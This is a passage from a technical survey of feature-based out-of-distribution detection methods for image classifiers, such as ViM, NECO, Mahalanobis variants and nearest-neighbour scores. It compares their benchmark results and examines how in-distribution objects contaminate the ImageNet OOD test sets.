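This is the cosine of the angle between the features and the space spanned by the weight vectors. It is 0.91 for A and 0.62 for B.

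*CORE* describes ViM as also projecting features onto the null space of W, but ViM takes its directions from the training features. In the example, the null space is the direction (−0.5, 0, 0, 1), while the residual lies along (0, 0, 0, 1). Moving along the residual direction raises the logit of class 1, but ViM treats it as suspicious because no training image has a component along it. Conversely, if training features vary a lot in a direction that the last layer ignores, ViM treats that variation as normal, while NuSA penalizes it.

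The difference matters for transformers. Liu, Lochman and Zach list ViT with 768 features and 1,000 classes, so its last layer need not have a null space. Its training features can still be concentrated in fewer than 768 directions, and ViM can compute its residual from the remaining ones.

### Results by test set

Wang and colleagues tested ViM first on BiT, a more accurate version of the ResNetv2-101 used for GradNorm, and on a ViT pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K. The table gives AUROC, except in the last column:

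| Classifier and score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, energy | 84.77 | 81.09 | 84.47 | 63.59 | 78.48 | 79.68 |
| BiT, residual alone | 80.58 | 97.66 | 76.76 | 81.57 | 84.14 | 56.23 |
| BiT, KL matching | 88.96 | 86.92 | 92.95 | 65.68 | 83.63 | 55.62 |
| BiT, ViM | 91.54 | 98.92 | 89.30 | 83.87 | 90.91 | 41.46 |
| ViT, energy | 97.11 | 93.39 | 98.66 | 90.46 | 94.90 | 22.43 |
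| ViT, residual alone | 92.72 | 92.21 | 98.57 | 88.23 | 92.93 | 30.23 |
| ViT, ViM | 97.61 | 95.34 | 99.41 | 92.55 | 96.23 | 18.07 |

On BiT, energy and the residual fail on different images, and ViM, which combines them, beats both on every test set. On Textures, FPR95 falls from 73.91% with energy to 4.69% with ViM. KL matching and ReAct both beat ViM on iNaturalist. MOS, which retrains the classifier with grouped classes, reached 98.15% AUROC on iNaturalist but did worse than ViM on the other three sets.

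Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the length of the residuals. On BiT, the average residual length is 8.16 for Textures, 4.65 for iNaturalist, and just above 5 for the other two sets. Telling an unknown plant from a known one may depend on subtle differences within the principal subspace, which the residual leaves out.

ViM improves less on ViT, partly because the energy score already works well on that model. ViT also does worse than BiT on Textures. Wang and colleagues suggest that ViT's upper layers respond strongly to local patches, which a texture can share with a real object.

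### GEN plus residual and six classifiers

Because ViM is a sum, it can use a different logit score in place of energy. Liu, Lochman and Zach use GEN, their entropy score, but multiply instead of adding:

GEN + residual = GEN × ‖r‖

GEN is negative, so a longer residual makes the score more negative. The product needs no α because rescaling all residuals by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. A scores −2.24 × 0 = 0 and B scores −2.24 × 6 = −13.4. However, a very small residual can cancel out a very uncertain prediction. For example, the input (4, 4, 4, 0) also scores 0, although its probabilities are uniform.

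Liu, Lochman and Zach repeated Wang and colleagues' experiments on six ImageNet classifiers, with nearly the same results. RepVGG is a convolutional network, and DeiT is a vision transformer trained without the larger dataset. The table gives AUROC averaged over the same four test sets:

| Classifier | Energy | Residual alone | ViM | GEN + residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.44 | 84.09 | 90.53 | 91.61 |
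| RepVGG | 76.29 | 83.96 | 87.65 | 87.49 |
| ResNet-50-D | 71.25 | 86.72 | 89.03 | 89.07 |
| ViT | 94.89 | 92.71 | 96.16 | 95.73 |
| Swin | 87.81 | 92.84 | 94.09 | 93.79 |
| DeiT | 72.81 | 84.19 | 85.28 | 85.59 |
| All six | 80.08 | 87.42 | 90.45 | 90.55 |

ViM beats both of its parts on all six classifiers, but its FPR95 is less consistent. On DeiT, its FPR95 is 69.81%, worse than MSP's 66.22% and much worse than the 59.68% of GEN alone, which needs no training data.

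Scene images are harder for ViM. Averaged over the six classifiers and the SUN and Places datasets, the residual alone has an AUROC of 77.03%, well below MSP's 83.08%. ViM reaches only 83.50%, while GEN + residual reaches 86.67%.

### The ordinary ResNet-50

ViM's main weakness is its performance on the ResNet-50 that most other papers use. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reports an average FPR95 of 61.81% for ViM on the four-dataset suite, worse than energy's 58.41%. ViM has a much lower FPR95 than energy does on Textures (14.95% versus 53.72%), but its FPR95 is 13 to 20 points higher on each of the other three datasets.

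This conclusion depends on the choice of test sets. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) added ImageNet-O, NINCO and OpenImage-O. Over all seven sets, ViM and energy had almost the same average FPR95 on a ResNet-50, but ViM's AUROC was higher, at 84.1% against 80.5%. Much of that lead comes from ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50. Energy's AUROC on that set was only 41.7%.

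The way ViM combines its two parts may also be at fault. In 2023, Xiaoyuan Guan and colleagues divided the residual by the feature norm and multiplied instead of subtracting:

energy × (1 − ‖r‖ / ‖z‖)

Here r is measured from the training mean. On the same ResNet-50, this product averaged an FPR95 of 49.50% and beat energy on all four datasets. Its FPR95 on Textures was 29.33%, worse than ViM's, so it seems to give the residual less weight. The residual can therefore help on scenes too if it doesn't dominate the score.

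### Subspace dimension, scale and cost

Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for the others, which leaves 1,048 residual dimensions in BiT and 256 in ViT. Performance changed little over a wide range of D in both models. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), which adjusts a covariance-weighted distance within the residual space, also found that the dimension had little effect over most of that range.

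They also multiplied α by various factors. A larger α gives more weight to the features and a smaller one gives more to the logits. Changing α could improve results on particular test sets, but no change helped on all of them, and the original value worked best overall.

Most of ViM's added computation happens before deployment. Wang and colleagues passed 200,000 training images through each network to find the principal subspace. This step doesn't require labels, and XᵀX can be accumulated in batches without storing all the features. But α depends on the residuals, so computing it requires either stored features or a second pass over some of the images.

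ViM leaves the predicted classes unchanged and needs little computation to score a new image. The columns of R are orthonormal, so ‖r‖ equals ‖Rᵀz′‖, and for BiT computing this takes about as many multiplications as the last layer. With features already extracted, ViM scored all 17,632 OpenImage-O images in 1.49 seconds on a CPU, while KL matching took 250 seconds and the Mahalanobis distance took 2,135.

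### NECO: the share inside the subspace

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, measure the part of the features inside the principal subspace as a share of the whole:

NECO = ‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖

where P projects onto the subspace. If ViM and NECO use the same origin and subspace, NECO² = 1 − ‖r‖²/‖z‖², so NECO depends on the relative length of the residual. A scores 1 and B scores 0.28. For transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the maximum logit, which brings back information about the classes.

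NECO is named after neural collapse. When training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class shrink toward their mean, and the class means spread out at equal angles. Ben Ammar and colleagues observed that the average OOD feature vector also becomes nearly perpendicular to the class means. They prove that, in the ideal case, this average vector has a NECO score of 0. They acknowledge that this doesn't mean individual OOD images score 0. The average can be perpendicular to the class means even when individual feature vectors are not, because their components along those means can cancel out, so the observation supports the score less strongly than the experiments do.

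Each cell gives average FPR95 and then average AUROC:

| Network and training set | Energy | Residual alone | ViM | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | 30.24 / 93.45 | 37.66 / 90.85 | 29.46 / 93.56 | 27.51 / 94.05 |
| SwinV2, ImageNet | 73.44 / 73.59 | 72.70 / 73.47 | 69.82 / 77.29 | 59.19 / 80.56 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.20 / 89.71 | 62.36 / 83.14 | 45.56 / 89.99 | 39.12 / 91.27 |
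| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 87.27 / 75.83 | 91.40 / 59.23 | 78.70 / 76.87 | 70.03 / 79.42 |

The residual fails when the OOD classes are similar to the training classes, which the CIFAR-100 averages don't show. With CIFAR-10 images as OOD, the residual alone had an AUROC of 45.99%, below chance, and it lowered ViM's AUROC to 67.61%, compared with 75.25% for energy and 70.26% for NECO.

NECO's performance also depends on the network. Ben Ammar and colleagues report weaker results on DeiT, and Peng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 75.0% with NECO on an ImageNet ResNet-50, nine points below ViM.

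### Kernel PCA: a curved subspace

A linear subspace may fit the training features poorly. If the features lie along a curve, the smallest subspace that contains the curve also contains many points far from it. Kernel PCA transforms the features nonlinearly, finds the principal subspace of the transformed features, and uses the residual from that subspace as the score.

Fang and colleagues' simpler version, CoP, only scales each feature vector to length 1 before the usual steps, which include subtracting the training mean. In the small example, the residual is 0 for A and 1.10 for B. It is 0.18 for (4, 4, 4, 0), which ViM misses, because the three training vectors lie in a plane and this input doesn't.

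CoRP adds a second transformation, which replaces the scaled vector z with 4,096 numbers of the form cos(ω_i · z + u_i), where ω_i and u_i are drawn at random once and then kept fixed. The dot product of two such lists approximates a Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖z_1 − z_2‖²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The resulting subspace can therefore follow curved regions. The Gaussian kernel worked very badly without the scaling.

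Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in an extension of this work, replace the random numbers with a Nyström approximation, which describes each image by its similarity to 2,048 training images. They choose the training images with the lowest energy, since these should lie near the boundary between ID and OOD. These are FPR95 results for the ordinary ResNet-50:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
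|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 68.86 | 79.62 | 83.81 | 14.95 | 61.81 | 85.83 |
| CoP | 67.25 | 75.53 | 82.48 | 8.33 | 58.40 | 83.86 |
| CoRP | 50.07 | 62.56 | 72.76 | 9.02 | 48.60 | 87.53 |
| CoRP × energy | 26.85 | 40.38 | 51.26 | 12.11 | 32.65 | 92.61 |
| Nyström version | 38.61 | 43.47 | 57.35 | 13.16 | 38.15 | 91.02 |

The kernel helps most on the natural scenes and plants where ViM performs poorly. Its advantage shrinks when ReAct supplies the logit score. ReAct combined with the linear relative residual has an average FPR95 of 18.66%, compared with 17.68% for CoRP and 15.26% for the Nyström version. On a ViT, ViM's FPR95 of 38.83% was better than that of either kernel version alone. Only the two kernels together did better, at 32.20%.

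### The direction of the residual

ViM uses only the length of the residual, so two residuals of equal length count the same even if one is typical of the predicted class. *CORE* uses direction instead. It removes from z the part parallel to the predicted class's weight vector and calls the rest z⊥. The score adds two terms, each standardized on training images:

CORE = energy + cos(z⊥, average z⊥ direction of the predicted class)

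The cosine is 1.00 for A and −0.58 for B. About 13 training images per class are enough to estimate the directions on ImageNet. Across three ImageNet networks and two CIFAR-100 networks, *CORE* reports an average AUROC of 84.9%, versus 80.6% for energy. *CORE* argues that the two terms fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of z. This claim is too strong, since z⊥ is perpendicular to only one weight vector and can still change the other logits. The measured correlation between the terms was 0.30 to 0.40.

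Peng and colleagues' D-KNN method measures an image's distance to nearby training features separately in the principal and residual subspaces. It standardizes both distances before adding them, so the larger variation in the principal subspace can't dominate the sum. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, D-KNN had an average AUROC of 93.7%, while ViM had 67.6%, below even MSP's 83.2%. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, D-KNN had 85.2% and ViM had 84.1%.

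*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also scores two parts of the activations separately, one that carries the classification signal and one that contributes little. Detection worked best when the two parts had equal norms. On a ViT, the method raised SCALE's near-OOD AUROC by 18.09 points and GEN's by 2.15. SCALE had much more room to improve because its scaling factor breaks down when activations can be negative.

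## Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances

Distance scores, unlike ViM's residual, measure how far a feature vector lies from the mean training feature vector of the nearest class or from the feature vectors of individual training images.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Each class has its own mean μ_k, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class mean:

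Σ = average of (z − μ_y)(z − μ_y)ᵀ over the training images, where y is the image's class

MD_k = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

Mahalanobis = −min_k MD_k

The inverse of Σ gives more weight to directions in which training features vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.01 within each class. A deviation of 2 from the class mean adds 4/4 = 1 to MD_k for the first feature and 4/0.01 = 400 for the second. The class-mean cosine from the MaxCos section does not weight directions by their variance.

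Lee and colleagues chose a Gaussian model because of its connection to the softmax. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, the probability of class k is proportional to exp(−MD_k/2). Multiplying out the distance gives

MD_k = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves a linear function of z, like the logits of an ordinary classifier. The Mahalanobis score keeps that term, so it can separate inputs that have identical logits.

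Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on features that aren't Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested each class's features for normality, and the features failed.

### When the covariance has no inverse

Each class in the small example has a single training image, so that image's feature vector is the class mean. All deviations are zero, so Σ is the zero matrix and has no inverse. A real network has a milder form of this problem if some feature never varies across the training images, or if one feature is an exact linear combination of others.

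One remedy is to add a constant C to the diagonal of Σ, as Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) do in *COMBOOD*. With C = 1, Σ becomes the identity matrix and MD_k is the ordinary squared distance. This correctly ranks A, which scores 0, above B, which scores −45. The OOD input (4, 4, 4, 0), which DICE and ViM rank above A, scores −18.

Another remedy is a pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ only in directions with nonzero variance and ignores the others. In the example, it would ignore every direction and give both inputs a score of 0. Ignoring directions is a risk in real networks too, because a feature that was inactive in training may be the one that distinguishes an OOD image.

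### From several layers to one

The full method of Lee and colleagues computes a Mahalanobis score at the end of each block of the network, after averaging each channel over the image. It also changes the pixels slightly to raise each score, as ODIN does. A logistic regression, which is a small classifier trained on ID and OOD images, then chooses how much weight each layer gets. These are the results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD images:

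| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.53 | 89.88 |
| ODIN | 13.45 | 96.65 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 45.49 | 93.92 |
| … with the pixel change | 7.74 | 98.30 |
| … with several layers | 8.55 | 98.37 |
| … with both | 3.58 | 99.14 |

The single-layer score was much worse than ODIN, and the additional steps had the advantage of being tuned on 1,000 images from the same OOD set. Lee and colleagues also tuned these steps without OOD images, using ID images altered to fool the classifier. Tuning this way usually worked well, but with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, it raised FPR95 on house numbers from 8.1% to 58.1%.

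*Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the combination of layers because combining them requires OOD data. According to Müller and Hein, the field has since moved to using only penultimate-layer features. From here on, "Mahalanobis" means that version.

### Relative Mahalanobis: subtracting what all classes share

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract a second distance that ignores class. They fit one Gaussian to all the training features together and call the distance to it MD_0:

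relative Mahalanobis = −min_k (MD_k − MD_0)

If the class means are all equal along some direction, the variance within classes along that direction equals the overall variance. The direction then adds the same amount to MD_k and MD_0, and the subtraction cancels it. Where the class means differ, the overall variance is larger, so MD_0 is less sensitive than MD_k and much of the class distance remains.

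Ren and colleagues tested the subtraction on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and it raised AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%. OOD images were farther away than ID images only along the 120 directions with the most variance. The other directions added about the same distance for both, and their total obscured the difference.

The small example shows the disadvantage. Adding 1 to the diagonal of both covariance matrices gives:

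| | Nearest MD_k | MD_0 | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B (OOD) | 45 | 39 | −6 |

B's fourth activation adds 36 to both distances, so it cancels out, and B would still score −6 if that activation were 600. The ranking is correct only because B's first three features also fit no class well. Relative Mahalanobis can therefore miss a far-OOD image that is unusual only in ways unrelated to the classes.

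The benefit of the subtraction also depends on whether the model has been fine-tuned. On a pretrained ViT, with the same two datasets, the subtraction raised AUROC from 67.19% to 79.91%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, it lowered AUROC from 94.42% with plain Mahalanobis distance to 93.09% with the relative version. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes most features useful for telling classes apart, which would leave less for the subtraction to cancel.

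Adjusting the covariance can also improve near-OOD detection. With ResNet-18 networks, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* raised the Mahalanobis score's average AUROC on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets from 68.78% to 79.83%.

### Nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing a new image with individual training images. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and use the distance to the k-th closest training vector:

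KNN = −‖z/‖z‖ − (k-th nearest training vector, also scaled)‖

The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The score therefore ranks training images by angle, just as the class-mean cosine ranks classes.

With k = 1, A coincides with a training vector and has a distance of 0. B's cosine with each training vector is 0.23, so its distance is √(2 − 0.45) = 1.24, and B correctly ranks below A. The input (4, 4, 4, 0) has a distance of 0.61 and also ranks below A.

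Scaling the feature vectors lowered average FPR95 by 61 points on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss. On that network, ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, so even two ID images could be far apart without scaling.

The best k depends on how many training images the detector stores. Sun, Ming and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 on ImageNet. The best was 1,000 when they stored all the training images and 10 when they stored a random 1% of them, which is the same share of the stored images in both cases. Both values are slightly below the number of stored images per class. In the small example, which has one image per class, k = 2 is too large. A's second neighbour belongs to another class, so A's distance rises to 1, while (4, 4, 4, 0) stays at 0.61 and now looks more familiar than A.

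The main drawback of nearest-neighbour distance is storage. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so storing them for all 1.2 million training images takes about 2.5 billion numbers, or roughly 10 GB at four bytes each. The 1% sample needs about 100 MB. Mahalanobis distance needs only the class means and one matrix, which take about 25 MB.

The sample cost almost nothing in accuracy. These are FPR95 results for the usual ResNet-50 and the four-dataset suite:

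| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.00 | 98.50 | 98.40 | 55.80 | 87.43 | 55.47 |
| KNN, all images | 59.77 | 68.88 | 78.15 | 10.90 | 54.68 | 84.37 |
| KNN, 1% of images | 59.08 | 69.53 | 77.09 | 11.56 | 54.32 | 84.59 |

KNN has a lower average FPR95 than energy only because of Textures. It does worse on the other three datasets, much like ViM on the same network. KNN improves considerably when the network is trained with the contrastive loss, which gave an average FPR95 of 38.47%. Clipping the activations with ReAct lowered this to 26.45%.

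### Why the ImageNet results disagree

Mahalanobis performs very poorly in the table, with below-chance AUROCs of about 42% on SUN and Places. The numbers come from the ReAct paper. Sun, Ming and colleagues report identical values on every dataset, so their table doesn't count as independent confirmation.

In the ReAct paper, Sun, Guo and Li attribute the low score to the large number of classes, which they say makes the Gaussian model harder to fit, but that can't be the whole explanation. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also tested Mahalanobis on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and got an average AUROC of 90.93%. They used the same four OOD datasets plus OpenImage-O, and the extra dataset can't account for a difference of 35 points.

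The ReAct paper's ResNet-50 had an ID accuracy of 75.08%, while Park, Jung and Teoh's had 78.73%, which suggests a newer training recipe. The methods may also have differed, because the ReAct paper mentions training a separate binary classifier, as in the multi-layer version, but its appendix gives the single-layer formula. These comparisons therefore don't establish what caused the 55.47%.

Differences between networks are large enough to explain such a gap. Müller and Hein (2024) tested 296 vision transformers in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*. Mahalanobis gave the best results on NINCO with ImageNet-21k pretraining, with an FPR95 below 30% on the best networks, but its FPR95 was often above 90% with CLIP pretraining.

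The ranking of Mahalanobis and KNN can also reverse within one architecture. On a ViT-B/16, Sun, Ming and colleagues found that KNN had a much lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis on all four datasets. On another ViT-B/16, Park, Jung and Teoh measured an average AUROC of 91.73% for Mahalanobis and 87.62% for KNN.

### Mahalanobis++: scaling the features first

Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ (2025) scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. They argue that Mahalanobis fails on networks whose feature norms vary too much for the Gaussian model. The squared L2 norm of a Gaussian vector is a sum over many dimensions, and the random variation in these dimensions mostly averages out. The norm should therefore stay close to

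√(trace(Σ) + ‖μ_k‖²)

On a SwinV2 transformer, the norms varied far more than this, both within and between classes. The distance therefore partly measured length, as the rescaling experiment in the MaxCos section showed. In the small example with C = 1, doubling A to (8, 2, 2, 0) likewise lowers its Mahalanobis score from 0 to −18, the same score as the OOD input (4, 4, 4, 0) gets. Scaling the vectors to length 1 removes this penalty.

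Scaling also made the shared covariance fit the individual classes better. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance differed from the shared variance. On SwinV2, scaling reduced the average deviation from 0.26 to 0.12. On a ViT-B/16 trained with AugReg, which combines augmentation and regularization, the deviation was 0.05 both before and after scaling. Mahalanobis worked well on that network without scaling.

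The results mostly agree with this account. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the five OpenOOD test sets. "21k" means pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative++ | KNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 53.1 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive loss | 95.5 | 44.5 | 90.2 | 63.7 | 47.0 | 72.0 |
| SwinV2-B, 21k | 41.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 35.7 |
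| ConvNeXtV2-L, 21k | 27.8 | 18.8 | 25.8 | 23.0 | 30.8 | 28.7 |
| ViT-B/16 AugReg, 21k | 25.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.5 | 54.3 | 26.9 |
| All 44 networks | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 | 48.9 | 41.9 |

Scaling made Mahalanobis worse on three networks. Two were AugReg transformers whose norms were already well behaved, and the third was the ordinary ResNet-50, although its FPR95 on NINCO still improved from 69.9% to 61.0%. Scaling helped most on the ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, where Mahalanobis had failed almost completely. Feature norms can therefore cause near-total failure with 1,000 classes, so they are a plausible cause of the ReAct result too.

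Scaling also removes most of the benefit of subtracting a class-blind distance, as the relative version does. On NINCO, the average FPR95 was 53.8% for Mahalanobis and 49.2% for the relative version. With scaling, the two were almost equal, at 42.9% and 43.2%. Mahalanobis++ also passed all 17 unit tests on three networks where Mahalanobis had failed between 5 and 14.

*MahaVar* (2026) extends Mahalanobis++ by using the distances to all classes. ID images tend to be much closer to one class mean than to the rest, so their distances vary more than those of OOD images. In the small example, with C = 1 and no scaling, A's squared distances are 0, 18 and 18, with a variance of 72, while B's are all 45, with a variance of 0.

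### fDBD and NNGuide

Some scores combine distances with information from the last layer. fDBD, the fast decision boundary detector, measures how far z would have to move for the classifier to choose a different class. The exact distance is slow to compute, because many planes can bound the region of one class. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, use the distance to a single plane, the one on which the predicted class m and another class k have equal logits:

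D_k = (ℓ_m − ℓ_k) / ‖w_m − w_k‖

fDBD = (average of D_k over all k ≠ m) / ‖z − μ‖

Here μ is the mean of all training features. D_k is never larger than the true distance, and it is exact for the nearest plane. The division is necessary because boundary distances grow as features move away from μ, for ID and OOD images alike. Without the division, an OOD image far from μ can look like an ID image close to μ.

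In the small example, both inputs are 2 away from each boundary. A is 2.45 from μ and B is 6.24, so A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.32.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, fDBD had an average FPR95 of 31.09%, compared with 33.66% for KNN, and took no longer than MSP. On the 44 ImageNet networks in the Mahalanobis++ experiments, it averaged 47.8%, worse than the 43.6% for GEN, which uses only the softmax output.

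NNGuide, from Park, Jung and Teoh, multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to training images:

NNGuide = energy(z) × average of energy(z_i) × cos(z, z_i) over k training images

It uses the k stored images with the largest product of energy and cosine, so confident training images count more. By default, it stores a random 1% of the training set and uses k = 10. With k = 1, A scores 16.77 and B scores 3.80, but (4, 4, 4, 0) scores 17.05, slightly above A, because its energy is high.

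On the ResNet-50 that Park, Jung and Teoh used, NNGuide lowered average FPR95 to 27.81%, from 40.01% with energy and 42.73% with KNN. Adding ReAct lowered it to 19.72% on the four-dataset suite. On the 44 networks, NNGuide's average FPR95 was 44.8%, better than energy (53.0%) and KNN (48.9%) but ten percentage points worse than Mahalanobis++.

### GRAM and COMBOOD

The GRAM score, which Chandramouli Sastry and Sageev Oore proposed in 2020, measures how unusual the combinations of activations are in the intermediate layers. A Gram matrix contains the products of every pair of channels in a layer, summed over positions in the image. GRAM records the range of each entry on training images of each class. For a new image, it adds up how far the entries fall outside the ranges for the predicted class.

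GRAM detects a change in visual style better than a new class. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, *COMBOOD* reports that GRAM has an AUROC of 97.17% on handwritten digits but only 46.99% on CIFAR-10, whose images look much like the training data.

COMBOOD adds a nearest-neighbour score to a Mahalanobis score and computes them from different features. The nearest-neighbour part uses penultimate features scaled to length 1. The Mahalanobis part uses the smallest and largest values that enter each activation layer, which gives only two numbers per layer, and it measures the distance to one overall mean. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking,

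COMBOOD = −√n × log(nearest-neighbour distance) − (Mahalanobis distance)² / 2

where n is the number of features. Rajasekaran and colleagues argue that the layer extremes restore information about magnitude that scaling removes from the penultimate features.

COMBOOD improved slightly on KNN with an ImageNet ResNet-50, raising average AUROC from 80.81% to 81.38% on near-OOD images and from 98.01% to 98.44% on far-OOD images. These averages use an older OpenOOD division that counts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, COMBOOD did better than KNN on far-OOD images (85.86% against 82.40%) but worse on near-OOD images (78.76% against 80.18%). Rajasekaran and colleagues compared COMBOOD with KNN, ODIN, GRAM and Mahalanobis, but not with ViM or Mahalanobis++, which are stronger baselines on many ImageNet networks.

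## What the ImageNet test sets measure

Many images in the common OOD test sets aren't OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each set for objects from the ImageNet-1K classes and excluded unclear cases. More than half of the remaining Places images showed such an object.

### ID objects in the OOD sets

Some of this contamination comes from the class lists. Huang and Li chose Places classes that they believed were missing from ImageNet-1K, but their choices include "hayfield" and "cornfield", and "hay" and "corn" are ID classes. The "underwater" photographs mostly show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are ID classes too. Textures includes "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed" surfaces, although ImageNet-1K has classes for honeycombs and spider webs. Wang and colleagues removed four such classes from Textures, but 20.0% of the remaining images showed ID objects.

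Other ID objects appear in the OOD images by accident. For example, a photograph of a table knife also shows a plate, and the stripes in a "striped" texture image belong to a zebra.

Test sets drawn from the full ImageNet database have a further problem, because some of its classes contain an ID class or are part of one. The Semantic Shift Benchmark, for example, includes "rainbow lorikeet", although "lorikeet" is an ID class. The WordNet tree doesn't record every overlap. "Police dog" sits neither above nor below another dog class in the tree, yet its images mostly show German shepherds, which are an ID class.

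The last column of this table gives the FPR95 that a perfect detector would get, as explained below:

| Test set | Images with an ID object | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% |

With 400 images per set, the larger percentages could be off by about five points. The survey didn't cover SUN, the last of the suite's four datasets. SUN also consists of outdoor scenes, so it probably has some of the same overlaps as Places.

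### How contamination punishes a better classifier

Let c be the share of images in an OOD test set that show an ID object. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, a perfect detector would accept 95% of these images and reject all the others. Its measured FPR95 would therefore be 0.95c, which is 0.95 × 59.5% = 56.5% on Places. Its AUROC would be 1 − c/2, or about 70% on Places, because it could do no better than chance on the images with ID objects.

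Published results are often better than this supposedly perfect score. With the usual ResNet-50, ReAct has an FPR95 of 33.85% on Places, and the nearest-neighbour score has 10.90% on Textures. A detector can get below the limit only by rejecting images that show ID objects, which the benchmark counts as correct. Even if ReAct accepted no truly OOD images from Places, it must have rejected at least 43% of the Places images that show ID objects.

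A better classifier recognizes more of the ID objects, so it loses this undeserved credit. If a detector accepts a share a of the images with ID objects and a share f of the OOD images, then

measured FPR95 = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Two invented detectors show the effect on Places:

| | Accepts, of images with ID objects (a) | Accepts, of OOD images (f) | Measured FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker classifier | 40% | 20% | 31.9% |
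| Stronger classifier | 90% | 10% | 57.6% |

The stronger classifier makes half as many mistakes on OOD images, but its measured FPR95 is nearly twice as high.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found OOD test images that contain ID objects when they compared a ViT with a ResNet-50, using MSP as the score. In a photograph of an empty desert road, the ViT confidently recognized a roadside pole, which belongs to an ID class, while the ResNet-50 recognized nothing with confidence. In a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background, the ViT recognized the oranges, while the ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence. Because both images were labeled OOD, the ViT's high confidence was counted as an error and the ResNet-50's low confidence as correct.

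### Whether cleaning changes the ranking

Removing the images that show ID objects lowers FPR95 more for some scores than for others. On a ViT, Mahalanobis and MSP were almost tied on the 400 images sampled from Places, at 58.3% and 59.5%, but dropped to 32.0% and 39.9% on the images that remained. The gap also widened on Species, a collection of wildlife photographs in which 57.0% of the images showed ID objects. Mahalanobis fell from 49.5% to 16.3% on that dataset, and MSP fell from 66.2% to 40.7%.

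Zhang and colleagues questioned how much this matters for the other sets. They computed AUROC for an ordinary ResNet-50 on each full test set and on the clean images from the survey. For most scores, AUROC was higher on the clean images, by about ten points on Species and three to seven on Places. They saw no notable change on SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures or OpenImage-O and kept those four in OpenOOD.

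For SSB-hard, that conclusion is too generous. The average change is small, but the scores move in different directions:

| Score | Places, full | Places, clean | SSB-hard, full | SSB-hard, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.55 | 86.00 | 72.09 | 75.62 |
| Energy | 83.97 | 90.06 | 72.08 | 72.20 |
| GradNorm | 86.05 | 89.33 | 71.90 | 68.16 |
| ReAct | 90.93 | 95.32 | 73.03 | 74.42 |
| ASH | 90.48 | 93.97 | 72.89 | 71.69 |
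| Relative Mahalanobis | 73.27 | 80.05 | 71.77 | 77.18 |
| ViM | 79.94 | 85.66 | 65.54 | 65.80 |
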